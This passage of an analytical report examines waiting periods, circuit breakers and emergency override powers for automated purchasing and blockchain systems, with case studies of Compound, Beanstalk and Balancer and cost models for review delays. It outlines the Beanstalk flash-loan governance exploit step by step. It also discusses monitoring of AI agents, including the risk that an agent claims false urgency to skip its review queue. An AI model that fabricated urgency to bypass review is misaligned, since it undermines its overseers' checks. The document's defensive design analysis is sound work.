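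It suggests as remedies mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and circuit breakers that respond in stages to unusual amounts of switching. The marketplace would run both, because no single firm can see the whole pattern or slow its competitors' agents. A uniform delay might not be enough. If every agent still responds to the same old price after an hour, the market may swing just as widely, only more slowly. A delay is useful if sellers or the marketplace act during it, or if agents' delays differ enough to spread out the switching.

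The same framework would add a cooling-off period before a transaction clears, so that an agent's owner has time to catch a mistake. In its example, an owner cuts a spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent relies on the old limit and agrees to pay more than $10,000.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of a more distant danger, that general intelligence might emerge from many specialised agents working together before any single agent has it. They propose markets that would keep agents apart from the open internet and real financial systems, with circuit breakers and rate limits among several layers of protection. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons, so a circuit breaker that relies on the same faulty monitor as the human overseers would add little.

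*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites limit the rate of agents' requests instead of blocking agents. An anonymous personal agent would get the same limited free access as an anonymous human visitor, while an agent that proved whom it represented would get the access included in that person's subscription. Each website would choose its own limits. An unidentified agent could get around its limit by returning as several anonymous visitors.

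Waiting periods may slow very capable agents the most in relative terms. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports this result from simulations in which agents had to wait for authorisation. Suppose one agent needs 100 days to find a workable plan and another needs an hour. A ten-day wait makes the slower agent's project 10% longer, but makes the faster agent's project take 241 times as long. The wait has this effect only if the plan cannot succeed without the authorisation, so an agent that finds another route keeps its whole advantage.

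*Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes existing delays as obstacles to agents that buy and sell on their own. It gives a typical limit of 100 requests a minute for payment services; the firm's buyer sends orders at six times that rate. Card payments take one to two days to settle, and international transfers take three to five. Removing these delays would let an honest agent finish its work sooner but give the firm less time to stop a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

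## What waiting costs and how long it should last

A longer wait generally makes mistakes easier to stop but slows everything else, so the firm has to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth.

### Four costs of waiting

Missed opportunities are the most obvious cost of waiting, and they are easy to overstate. A discount may expire while a firm's order is on hold. But if the firm didn't plan to send the order until Friday, holding it until Thursday costs nothing. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) proves a similar result for a company that has to postpone a product launch. The delay costs the company something only if it would otherwise have launched before the delay ended. Even if launching at once looked best, the loss is smaller than a standard discounted cash flow estimate suggests, because the company may learn during the delay that the launch is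 no longer worthwhile.

Waiting can also let harm continue. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) measure the loss from delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. One of their examples is a patient with internal bleeding, whose chances depend on how long the bleeding lasts, including the time before diagnosis. Suppose the firm's buyer is losing $1,000 an hour to a fraudulent supplier and a manager notices after six hours. If removing a supplier takes 24 hours' notice, the firm loses $24,000 on top of the $6,000 already gone.

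A firm that waits may lose the stock or the customer to a rival that does not. This risk depends on what other firms do, so it can disappear if every firm waits equally long.

Finally, a rule that delays every change also delays fixes for errors. This happened in September 2021 to Compound, the lending service with the two-day timelock.

### Compound in September 2021

Compound runs as a set of programs on Ethereum. At the time, it rewarded lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the programs. Compound's documentation describes two days of review, three of voting and two in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the process was meant to stop anybody from rushing malicious code through and to reduce the power of Compound Labs, the company that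 built the service.

Most of the dates are in Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* and Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | A developer submits Proposal 62, which would allow separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers |
| 29 September | The change takes effect after a vote of 729,781 to 0, and a bug lets some users claim far too much COMP |
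| Within hours | Another member submits Proposal 63, which would switch rewards off temporarily |
| 3 October | Somebody refills the pool that pays the rewards |
| 6 October | The author of Proposal 63 withdraws it after the vote |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 takes effect and fixes the bug |

Rekt's *Overcompensated* traces the bug to two places where the code had ">" instead of ">=". Compound Labs and several other members had checked the proposal, but nobody spotted the error in the eight days before the proposal took effect.

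About three and a half hours after the bug appeared, users had claimed 168,000 of the 280,000 COMP in the pool, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Nobody could stop the payments. The Compound team removed the claim function from its website, but users sent their claims straight to the program, according to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023). Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, asked people to return the tokens and keep 10%, and threatened to report those who didn't to the US tax authorities. He apologised two hours later, according to Morris's *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (2021).

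The first pool was soon almost empty. But new COMP also builds up in a reserve, and any user could trigger its transfer to the pool. According to Rekt's *Compound*, nobody had done so for about two months. Three and a half days after the bug appeared, a user triggered the transfer, which made another 202,000 tokens available.

Meanwhile, voters had found a problem with Proposal 63. It would have caused failures in other services that claimed COMP automatically for their users. It won the vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author withdrew it for this reason. So the delay gave people time to find a fault in the repair, even though it had not helped them find the original bug. Proposal 64 avoided the side effect but had to go through its own week, so the bug lasted nine days. (Blockworks dates the repair a day later than Compound's own digest, which is probably the better record.)

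### What Compound lost

Reports of the amount differ mainly because they count different tokens at different prices. Bloomberg News' *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* counts both pools, while Tally, a newsletter on blockchain governance, subtracts the tokens that users returned or never claimed.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 168,000 COMP claimed on the first evening | The Block |
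| $80 million | 280,000 COMP in the first pool | The Block |
| More than $90 million | The first pool at a higher price | Morris |
| $147 million | The first pool, $22 million claimed after the refill and $45 million still unclaimed | Rekt |
| $160 million | Both pools, about 482,000 COMP | Bloomberg News |
| $60 million | About 190,000 COMP still missing after returns | Tally |

*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) puts the loss at $50 million, but that covers only the first evening's claims. By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 COMP and left 130,000 unclaimed, and about 200,000 were still missing. At roughly $300 each, the missing tokens were worth $60 million, the best figure for the final loss. COMP holders bore that loss, because their tokens now made up a smaller share of the total. Customers' deposits were never at risk.

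The slow repair caused only part of this loss. Users took most of the first pool within hours, so even a one-day process would have been too late to save it. But a repair within three days would have come before the refill, from which users claimed about 72,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of their total.

The same thing happened again in August 2022, when a faulty update froze Compound's $800 million ether market although three audits had approved the code (Gilbert, *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug*). ForkLog reports that within an hour a company proposed undoing the update. The repair still took a week, during which customers could not withdraw their ether. They also risked losing their collateral as soon as the market reopened if the price of ether had fallen far enough.

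These two accidents are a poor basis for judging the seven-day rule, because they don't include any attacks that the rule discouraged. After the first accident, Tally suggested that shorter delays might make sense, since a hostile takeover of the vote seemed unlikely, but Compound has largely kept the rule. A proposal on Goverland (2026) gives the length of the process as 6.5 days.

### A simple model of the best wait

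A simple model can show how the length of a wait should depend on the reviewer. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose the firm's rule-maker wants to add a supplier to the approved list. The cost of waiting d hours first is

cost = a·d + B·exp(−d/τ)

Here a is the cost of each hour of delay, and B is the expected loss if nobody checks the change. If there is a 1% chance that the supplier is a fraud who would take $1 million, B is $10,000. The reviewer takes τ hours on average to stop a bad change, including the time to notice it. The term exp(−d/τ) is the chance that a bad change has not been stopped after d hours. It is 37% when d = τ and 5% when d = 3τ.

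The firm should keep waiting as long as another hour prevents more loss than it costs. The two are equal when a = (B/τ)·exp(−d/τ), which gives a best wait of

d = τ·ln(B/(aτ))

If B is no greater than aτ, the best wait is zero. With a = $100 per hour and B = $10,000, the results for three reviewers are:

| Reviewer | τ | Best wait | Cost of the delay | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
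| AI reviewer | 36 seconds | 5.5 minutes | $9 | $1 | $10 |
| Manager | 5 hours | 15 hours | $1,500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Slow committee | 100 hours | None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The wait has to suit whoever does the review. If the firm copied the AI reviewer's 5.5-minute wait but left the review to the manager, the manager would stop fewer than 2% of bad changes in time. Smaller errors matter less. Halving or doubling the manager's 15-hour wait raises the total cost from $2,000 to about $3,000, so even a rough estimate of τ is useful.

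As the reviewer gets slower (as τ rises), the best wait first gets longer, peaking at about 37 hours when τ is also 37 hours. It then shrinks to zero at τ = 100 hours. For the slow committee, waiting a day would cost $2,400 and reduce the expected loss by only about $2,100.

Going ahead without waiting still isn't safe, because the full $10,000 expected loss remains. The firm should instead reduce the stakes or find another check. If it limited a new supplier to $100,000 of orders until the committee had finished, its maximum loss to fraud would fall from $1 million to $100,000, and B would fall to $1,000. It could also ask the supplier's bank to confirm the account, which might take an hour. If neither is possible and the stakes are much higher, a long wait becomes worthwhile again, and with B at $1 million, the committee's best wait is about 19 days.

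### Costs that change over time

The model assumes that every hour of delay causes the same loss. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013) make the same assumption in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, for a system that decides when to interrupt someone about an email, but they acknowledge that losses may not grow steadily. For example, an hour's delay in reading an email about a meeting matters much more before the meeting than after it.

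Horvitz and Seiver distinguish urgent cases, in which the loss grows with every delay, from deadlines, before which delay does little or no harm. If the only cost of waiting is losing a $10,000 discount that expires in ten hours, the manager should have almost the full ten hours, which cuts the expected loss from a bad change to about $1,400. If the supplier is instead equally likely to withdraw the discount at any time in those ten hours, each hour of waiting costs $1,000 on average, and the best wait is about 3.5 hours.

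### Reviewers who miss the problem

The model also assumes that the reviewer starts at once and eventually catches every bad change. A manager who checks the queue only at 9 a.m. each day would miss a change announced at 10 a.m., because a 15-hour wait would end at 1 a.m. the next day.

Some faults escape review however long it lasts, as Compound's did. If q is the share of the expected loss that comes from faults the reviewer can find, the best wait becomes τ·ln(qB/(aτ)). If q is one half in the manager's case, the wait falls from 15 hours to 11.5, and $5,000 of expected loss remains no matter how long the firm waits. If q is only one twentieth, waiting is not worthwhile.

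The reviewer's speed also depends on how much evidence it needs. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which studies alerts about failing AI agents, proves that giving accuracy more weight relative to delay never makes an ideal monitor raise an alarm earlier. A firm that wants fewer false alarms may therefore have to accept a larger τ and adjust the wait, though the proof does not cover monitors that learn from data when to raise an alarm.

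A reviewer who finds a problem still needs the power to stop it. In July 2024, somebody proposed transferring 499,000 COMP to an outside program called goldCOMP. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) recounts that critics flagged the proposal on Compound's public forum, but nobody could veto it. Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* reports that voters then sought an extra two-day delay on future transfers, but dropped the idea when the two sides reached a truce. More time would have helped only if opponents could have used it to win over voters or cancel the proposal. A proposal by cylon, PGov and RexShinka (2025) notes that a community group had recently gained the power to cancel malicious proposals.

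### Actions that affect one another

The model treats each change separately, but one fault may affect many changes. Suppose ten held orders share a fault, a different manager examines each order, and any manager who finds the fault can stop all ten. With τ at 5 hours for each manager, the first discovery comes after half an hour on average. Delaying ten orders costs ten times as much as delaying one, but ten times as much is also at risk, so the best wait for the group is about 2.6 hours. If one manager has to examine all ten in turn, the best wait may be longer than 15 hours.

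Delays also add up when actions depend on one another. A project that needs five approvals in sequence, each with a 15-hour wait, takes more than three days.

A repair also depends in this way on the bad change it fixes. Suppose a bad change costs $1 million at once and $100,000 for every hour it stays in force. If the repair also has to wait 15 hours, each bad change that gets through costs another $1.5 million. In the example, 1% of changes are bad and the manager misses 5% of those, so the wait for repairs adds $750 to the average cost of a change. The firm could avoid most of that cost by giving repairs a shorter wait, provided that nobody can pass off an ordinary change as a repair.

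### Rare catastrophes

Expected cost doesn't show whether a loss could ruin a firm. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected cost of $10,000, so the model gives the same wait for both. A firm worth $50 million would survive the first loss but not the second.

For losses like the second, the firm could set the highest chance of ruin it will accept and calculate the delay from that. To cut the chance from one in a million to one in a billion, it would have to wait τ·ln(1,000), or about 35 hours with the manager. But the model is weakest here, because it assumes that each further 11.5 hours makes a missed fault ten times less likely, while a manager who has overlooked a fault for two days will probably keep overlooking it. For an action that could destroy the firm, requiring a reviewer's approval is safer than letting the action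 run when a timer ends.

Designers of blockchain systems usually base waits on the worst case instead of an average. On the rollups that Berger and colleagues study, honest users' confirmations are delayed to protect against rare attacks. Faster infrastructure can shorten the wait. Ruan and Zhang estimate that their one-hour window could shrink to 10 to 15 minutes if the underlying blockchain settled transactions within seconds.

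### Pressure from competitors

A firm may shorten a wait because its rivals do, even if the shorter wait leaves them all worse off. Suppose two firms each rely on a manager who takes five hours, and each hour of delay costs $100 as before. Customers prefer the faster firm, so the slower firm loses $900 in business to its rival for each extra hour it waits.

Each firm then sees a cost of $1,000 for every hour it waits. Its best wait is about 3.5 hours, whatever the other firm does. If both wait that long, neither wins customers by being faster. But each has cut its protection against bad changes, and its expected cost is about $5,300, compared with about $2,000 if both had waited 15 hours.

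A common rule solves this problem. If a regulator required both firms to wait 15 hours, neither could win customers by skipping review, and each would save about $3,300 per change. The US rule on automated order checks is similar because it binds every broker with direct access to an exchange.

The rule has to cover every serious competitor, and someone has to be able to check compliance. Anyone can read the length of a timelock in a public blockchain program, but a regulator would need reliable records to know how long a private firm held an order. A uniform wait can also waste money. If a firm's AI reviewer needs only 5.5 minutes, a 15-hour wait would cost the firm about $1,500 instead of $9. The regulator could avoid this waste by requiring an effective check and letting firms choose how quickly to do it, but it would then have to test whether the checks work.

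Governments face similar pressure and have no common regulator. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* links the order to fears of a "democracy speed gap", in which authoritarian states adopt AI faster because they don't have to consult parliaments or courts. Enow responds that hasty deployment also causes harm, as when Chinese Covid apps wrongly confined people to their homes.

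Enow also suggests that democracies set requirements for each category of risk in advance, as the EU does, instead of approving every system separately. The article gives examples but no measurements, so it cannot show how large the advantage of speed is. But a government could adopt this suggestion without its rivals' agreement, because setting requirements in advance would shorten the wait for each system while keeping a check on it.

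## Emergency routes around a waiting period

Compound's reward bug lasted nine days because the repair had to wait as long as any other change. After an accident like that, designers often add an emergency route, a procedure that lets some group act without the normal waiting period. The slower the ordinary process, the more likely something urgent will come up before it ends.

But an emergency route is also an obvious place to attack, as was the administrator's account at UPCX, which had no delay. If an urgent change to the firm's purchasing rules takes five minutes and a single password, a thief will go after the password. Making the ordinary 24-hour process stricter wouldn't stop the thief, and it would give honest staff more reason to use the urgent route.

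### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk ran a currency called Bean on Ethereum, which was meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain related tokens received votes, and a successful proposal could change Beanstalk's program in any way or move the deposits. Ordinarily, nobody could carry out a proposal until voting had closed, but an emergency procedure let anybody carry it out during voting once 24 hours had passed and two thirds of the votes supported it.

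The attack went as follows, according to Beanstalk's record of a public meeting held the same day and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*:

1. The attacker deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to be allowed to make proposals.
2. On 16 April, the attacker submitted proposals 18 and 19. Number 19 would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Number 18 would hand Beanstalk's deposits to the attacker.
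3. Both proposals stayed in public view for just over 24 hours.
4. On 17 April, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction.
5. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them and received about 78% of the votes.
6. The attacker called the emergency procedure. The software confirmed that the proposal had not yet run, that 24 hours had passed, that voting was still open and that support exceeded two thirds.
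7. Proposal 18 moved the deposits. The attacker repaid the loans, sent $250,000 to Ukraine and kept 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million.

Steps 4 to 7 took place in a single transaction. The widely reported loss of about $182 million includes the Beans themselves, whose price fell from $1 to $0.22 after the attack.

### Two separate failures

The first failure was that nobody acted during the 24 hours. The founders did notice the malicious proposal, although Halborn, a security firm, writes that it apparently went unnoticed. They told the meeting they had found it strange that these were the first proposals from outside the group that developed Beanstalk. Only the Ukraine proposal had published code, and they assumed that somebody had submitted the same donation twice.

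Wango and colleagues explain that the founders could not check proposal 18 because its code was not yet on the blockchain. The proposal gave only an address calculated from the code in advance, and reviewers can use such an address to check a program only if they have a copy of its code. A rule that rejected any proposal with unreadable code would have stopped this one. The founders could also have stopped it by using their rights as owners of the program to pause Beanstalk and switch off voting, as they did a day later, after the attack.

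The second failure was that votes counted in full as soon as someone acquired them. The attacker acquired the votes only after the waiting period, so anyone who looked at the tally during those 24 hours would have seen little support for proposal 18. A week-long wait would not have helped, because the attacker could have borrowed the money at the end of the week.

The ordinary procedure did not have this weakness. As gmhacker.eth points out in *Hack Analysis*, it counted only votes cast before voting closed, so nobody could vote with borrowed money and carry out the proposal in one transaction. Compound's timelock, which Kiayias and Lazos cite as a safeguard against such attacks, comes after the vote. A day's wait at that stage would have let everyone see that an unknown account had suddenly produced a huge majority.

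Other remedies tie voting power to when people acquired their tokens. A system can count only the tokens people held before a proposal appeared, or give more weight to tokens that people have held for longer. Wango and colleagues note that the first excludes newcomers, while the second can give long-standing holders too much power.

Fixing either failure would have stopped this attack, but a system needs both fixes. An attacker with enough money could buy votes, hold them for months and then submit a proposal that looks innocent, which only a careful reviewer would catch. Reviewers who can read the code may still misunderstand it.

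Beanstalk's later rules, set out in its *BCM Process*, deal with both problems. A proposal can still pass after 24 hours with two thirds of the votes, but the count includes only votes that people held when voting began. Five of nine keyholders must then check that the code on the blockchain matches the published version before they carry out the proposal.

### The cost of stopping an attack

A group of keyholders can act faster than a full vote, but users have to trust it. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, put this trade-off into a formula. For a given emergency arrangement,

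expected cost = C + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

The sum runs over the kinds of attack h that might happen. p(h) is the chance of each kind, D(h) is how much that attack takes per hour, and T is how many hours the arrangement needs to stop it. B is the harm that stopping the system does to innocent users. C is the loss from having the emergency power at all, since users may value a service less if a few people can freeze it. The service bears this loss even if no attack ever comes.

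Suppose a service has a 5% chance each year of an attack that takes $1 million an hour. Keyholders who need half an hour to stop it would allow an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and a committee that needs 75 minutes would allow $62,500. If B is the same for both, the committee is the better choice when trusting the keyholders instead would cost the service more than $37,500 a year. If the service holds $20 million, a vote that takes seven days would allow an expected loss of $1 million a year, because the attack could take everything. The formula gives $8.4 million for the vote because it doesn't cap the loss at what the service holds, and so counts $168 million taken in a week.

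The treatment of B is also doubtful. Elem and Talmon count it once per incident because, they argue, a three-hour pause does not affect three times as many people as a one-hour pause. But a longer pause affects the same people for longer, as it did Compound's customers when their ether market was frozen for a week. Later in the paper, B depends on trading volume per minute, which makes sense as a cost only when multiplied by the length of the pause.

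C is the hardest to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate it from the service's market value, a discount rate and the mood of posts about past interventions. The 271 posts they analysed averaged 0.028, close to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. They did not test whether mood affects market value, and they advise treating C and B as aids to thinking.

### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 attacks and failures from 2016 to 2026. They judged that somebody could in theory have intervened in 601 of them, which together cost $9.6 billion. Somebody did so in 130. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses, so an emergency power is worth having mainly for a few very large attacks. (They also report that the losses follow a power law, citing a test with p < 0.001. In that test, such a small value normally counts against the fit, but the concentration of losses is clear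 without it.)

They checked the timing and outcome of 52 interventions in detail.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to stop the damage | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Full vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The times are in the expected order, because a person with a single key can act as soon as they are convinced, while a committee has to reach enough of its members. When attackers used compromised hardware wallets to steal $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council took just under two hours from the start of the attack to pause the service on every network.

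These times also leave out the period before anyone noticed, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, for example, went undetected for six days.

Slower bodies have higher success rates, but the rates are not comparable because the full-vote group has only five cases, most of them recoveries. In May 2025, for example, a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The computers that run Sui froze $162 million of it by blocking transactions from two addresses. Holders of 90.9% of the stake later voted to return the frozen money. Elem and Talmon give the vote a success score of 73%, almost exactly the share that was frozen before the vote. A full vote would have been far too slow to stop the theft.

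The gap between keyholders and delegated bodies is also weak evidence, because nine cases is a small sample and the two groups may have faced different attacks. Elem and Talmon consider delegated bodies the best compromise. Their data support the claim that these bodies are fast enough for many attacks, but not that they are more effective than keyholders.

Narrow interventions seem to work at least as well as broad ones. Measures aimed at particular accounts or features had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for measures that stopped a whole service or network. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 114. If this holds up, a service can often stop an attack without interrupting other users.

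### Balancer and the powers that expired

Balancer is an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens. Its second version allowed emergency pauses only in the first three months after launch, according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that such limits exist because users keep control of their own money, and a power to pause the exchange forever would undermine that.

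Attackers later stole money from pools that nobody could pause any more. *Payload PR*, a proposal on Balancer's forum, says that pausing could have prevented all the losses. It describes four-year pause windows for version 6, a new version of one type of pool. Many version 5 pools remained in use after their windows had closed.

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer's version 5 and version 6 pools. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, report that the attackers took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes. Rekt's *Balancer* recounts that automatic controls run by Hypernative, a monitoring firm, were triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. The version 5 pools stayed open to the attackers and accounted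 for most of the losses.

This is close to a natural experiment, because all the pools had the same flaw but the emergency power to pause them had expired for only one group. But the groups may also have differed in size, and the attackers may have chosen the pools that nobody could pause.

Other services tried to recover the money. The Sonic network froze the attacker's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds there were still lost, because the attacker had signed permissions that let an unfrozen address move them. Gnosis Chain froze $9.4 million and recovered it through a change to the whole network, which took about 30 days.

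Balancer's experience shows that a fixed date is a poor reason to end an emergency power, because a flaw does not disappear when the window closes. It does not show that such powers should last forever. Elem and Talmon suggest letting the power expire only after a milestone, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. However, a quiet period is weak evidence that code is safe, since the version 5 pools had run for years before the attack.

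### Pausing and changing

Beanstalk's emergency route let voters make any change to the service. If it had only let them pause the service, the attacker could have used the same borrowed votes to cause an outage, but not to steal funds. An emergency power is therefore much safer when it is limited to stopping a service.

Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes committees, appointed by voters, that can each pause certain parts of Lido without a vote. A committee can pause each part only once before it needs a full vote to reappoint it, and it cannot choose how long the pause lasts or end it early. It also loses its power if it does not check in at least once a year, in case its members have lost interest or lost their keys.

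The pause lasts 21 days, of which Lido allows about 10 for two votes, 4 for the minimum waiting period and 7 for analysis and coordination. This may be too short for a controversial repair, because Lido's customers can delay a decision by up to 45 days, and by longer if they leave. Lido's *GateSeal*, which describes an earlier tool, mentions a separate mechanism that extends a pause until the vote is over.

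A pause can itself cause harm. The freeze at Compound put borrowers' collateral at risk, and a firm that cannot buy a boiler part may have to send its staff home. Balancer reduces the harm by letting users withdraw their money from pools during a pause, which also gives whoever controls the pause less power over them.

Pausing also can't return stolen money. After the Balancer attack, StakeWise, a service whose tokens were in the affected pools, recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's account and creating new ones under its own control. Seven stakeholders shared this power. They could have used it on anyone's tokens, and StakeWise later began a vote to give it up.

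The Sui case suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a few people or programs can freeze the money within minutes and a larger group can then take days to vote on who should have it. The freeze gives the group time to decide by keeping the money in place until the vote ends.

The firm could therefore let an AI reviewer suspend a supplier at once, but still require the normal wait for adding a supplier, raising a spending limit or sending a refund. It could prepare for urgent changes, such as buying the boiler part, by keeping a small emergency budget and a short list of suppliers, so that an urgent order doesn't require changing the rules.

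### When emergencies become routine

Temporary powers often last. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. Some Israeli laws are valid only while the emergency continues, so ending it would mean replacing them. The same can happen with software. If the firm's staff get used to adding suppliers through the five-minute route, other departments will start promising deliveries that depend on it, and the 24-hour wait will become hard to restore.

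A written definition of an emergency helps. Beanstalk's rules count bugs and security flaws as emergencies, but not the economic health of the currency. The keyholders who act also decide whether the definition applies, so the rules require them to publish a report afterwards on the powers they used, their reasons and what the community still has to decide.

Companies also use emergency tools for purposes other than stopping theft. In January 2026, Tether, which issues a dollar-linked token, froze $182 million in accounts linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze to date. Governments know that a company that can freeze a thief's funds within minutes can freeze anyone else's as quickly, whether or not the freeze is justified.

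After the November attack, Balancer's monitoring firm, Hypernative, asked for the power to pause pools and vaults in Balancer's next version, according to a proposal on Goverland. The firm's record supports the request, but each successful use of an emergency power makes extending such powers easier to justify.

With later ratification, a measure ends after a set time unless the ordinary process approves it, so supporters have to make the case for keeping it. Lido's 21-day pause works this way. But ratification works only for reversible measures. If the firm's manager makes an urgent payment to a fraudulent supplier, a vote against it the next day won't bring back the money. Renewal can also become automatic, as it has in Israel. The firm could require a different manager to approve each renewal, and limit how many times anyone can use the urgent route in a month before it reviews the route.

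### Who may declare an emergency

An AI agent can raise thousands of alarms in a day, far more than a person can. Snowbridge's *RFC-0166* (2026), proposed in May, would let anyone halt Snowbridge, which moves assets between Ethereum and another blockchain called Polkadot. Halting it currently takes hours or days. Under the proposal, the software would start closing the bridge as soon as someone deposits 100,000 DOT, Polkadot's currency. Most steps would take effect almost immediately, while those on other networks would take one or two minutes. Transfers already in the queue would still go through.

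A body of Polkadot experts called the Fellowship then judges the alarm.

| Verdict | Deposit | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Returned | Stays closed until the Fellowship reopens it |
| Malicious | Lost | Starts to reopen at once |
| None within seven days | Returned | Starts to reopen automatically |

The team expects security researchers and people who run automatic monitors to be the most likely callers, and suggests that monitors could later have their own funded accounts. The deposit makes malicious alarms expensive, although somebody willing to lose it could still close the bridge once. It does much less to discourage careless alarms, because the proposal has no separate verdict for an honest mistake. The owner of a monitor that is often wrong might get the deposit back every time, as long as the alarms aren't malicious. A small charge for each false alarm would give the owner a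 reason to improve the monitor.

False alarms add up quickly when many agents can raise them. If 1,000 agents could each halt the firm's purchasing, and each raised one false alarm a year, purchasing would stop about 2.7 times a day. Requiring alarms from two different agents within ten minutes would reduce this to about once every 19 days, if the agents' mistakes were independent. But agents on the same model tend to make mistakes together, so the second alarm should come from a different kind of monitor, such as software that compares orders with deliveries.

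Waiting for a second alarm also slows the response to a real attack, so it makes sense for the requirement to depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. The settings below are illustrative.

| Effect of the alarm | Who may raise it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Holds one order | Any agent | An AI reviewer decides within a minute |
| Suspends one supplier | Any of three designated monitors | A manager confirms it within four hours, or orders resume |
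| Stops all purchasing | Two different monitors, or one manager | It ends after a day unless a second manager extends it |
| Lets an action skip its waiting period | A manager, never an agent | Another manager reviews it the next day |

The last row lists no agents because an agent trying to finish a task would have a reason to call it urgent. The buyer can report that the boiler has failed, but a person or a temperature sensor should confirm it before the order skips the queue.

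An attacker may also raise false alarms to wear people down. If staff restart purchasing ten times in a week and find nothing wrong, they may restart it the eleventh time without checking. Lido's rule that a committee can pause each part only once would help here too. Once a monitor had used its one halt, a manager would have to decide whether the alarm had been worth the interruption before restoring the monitor's power to halt purchasing again.
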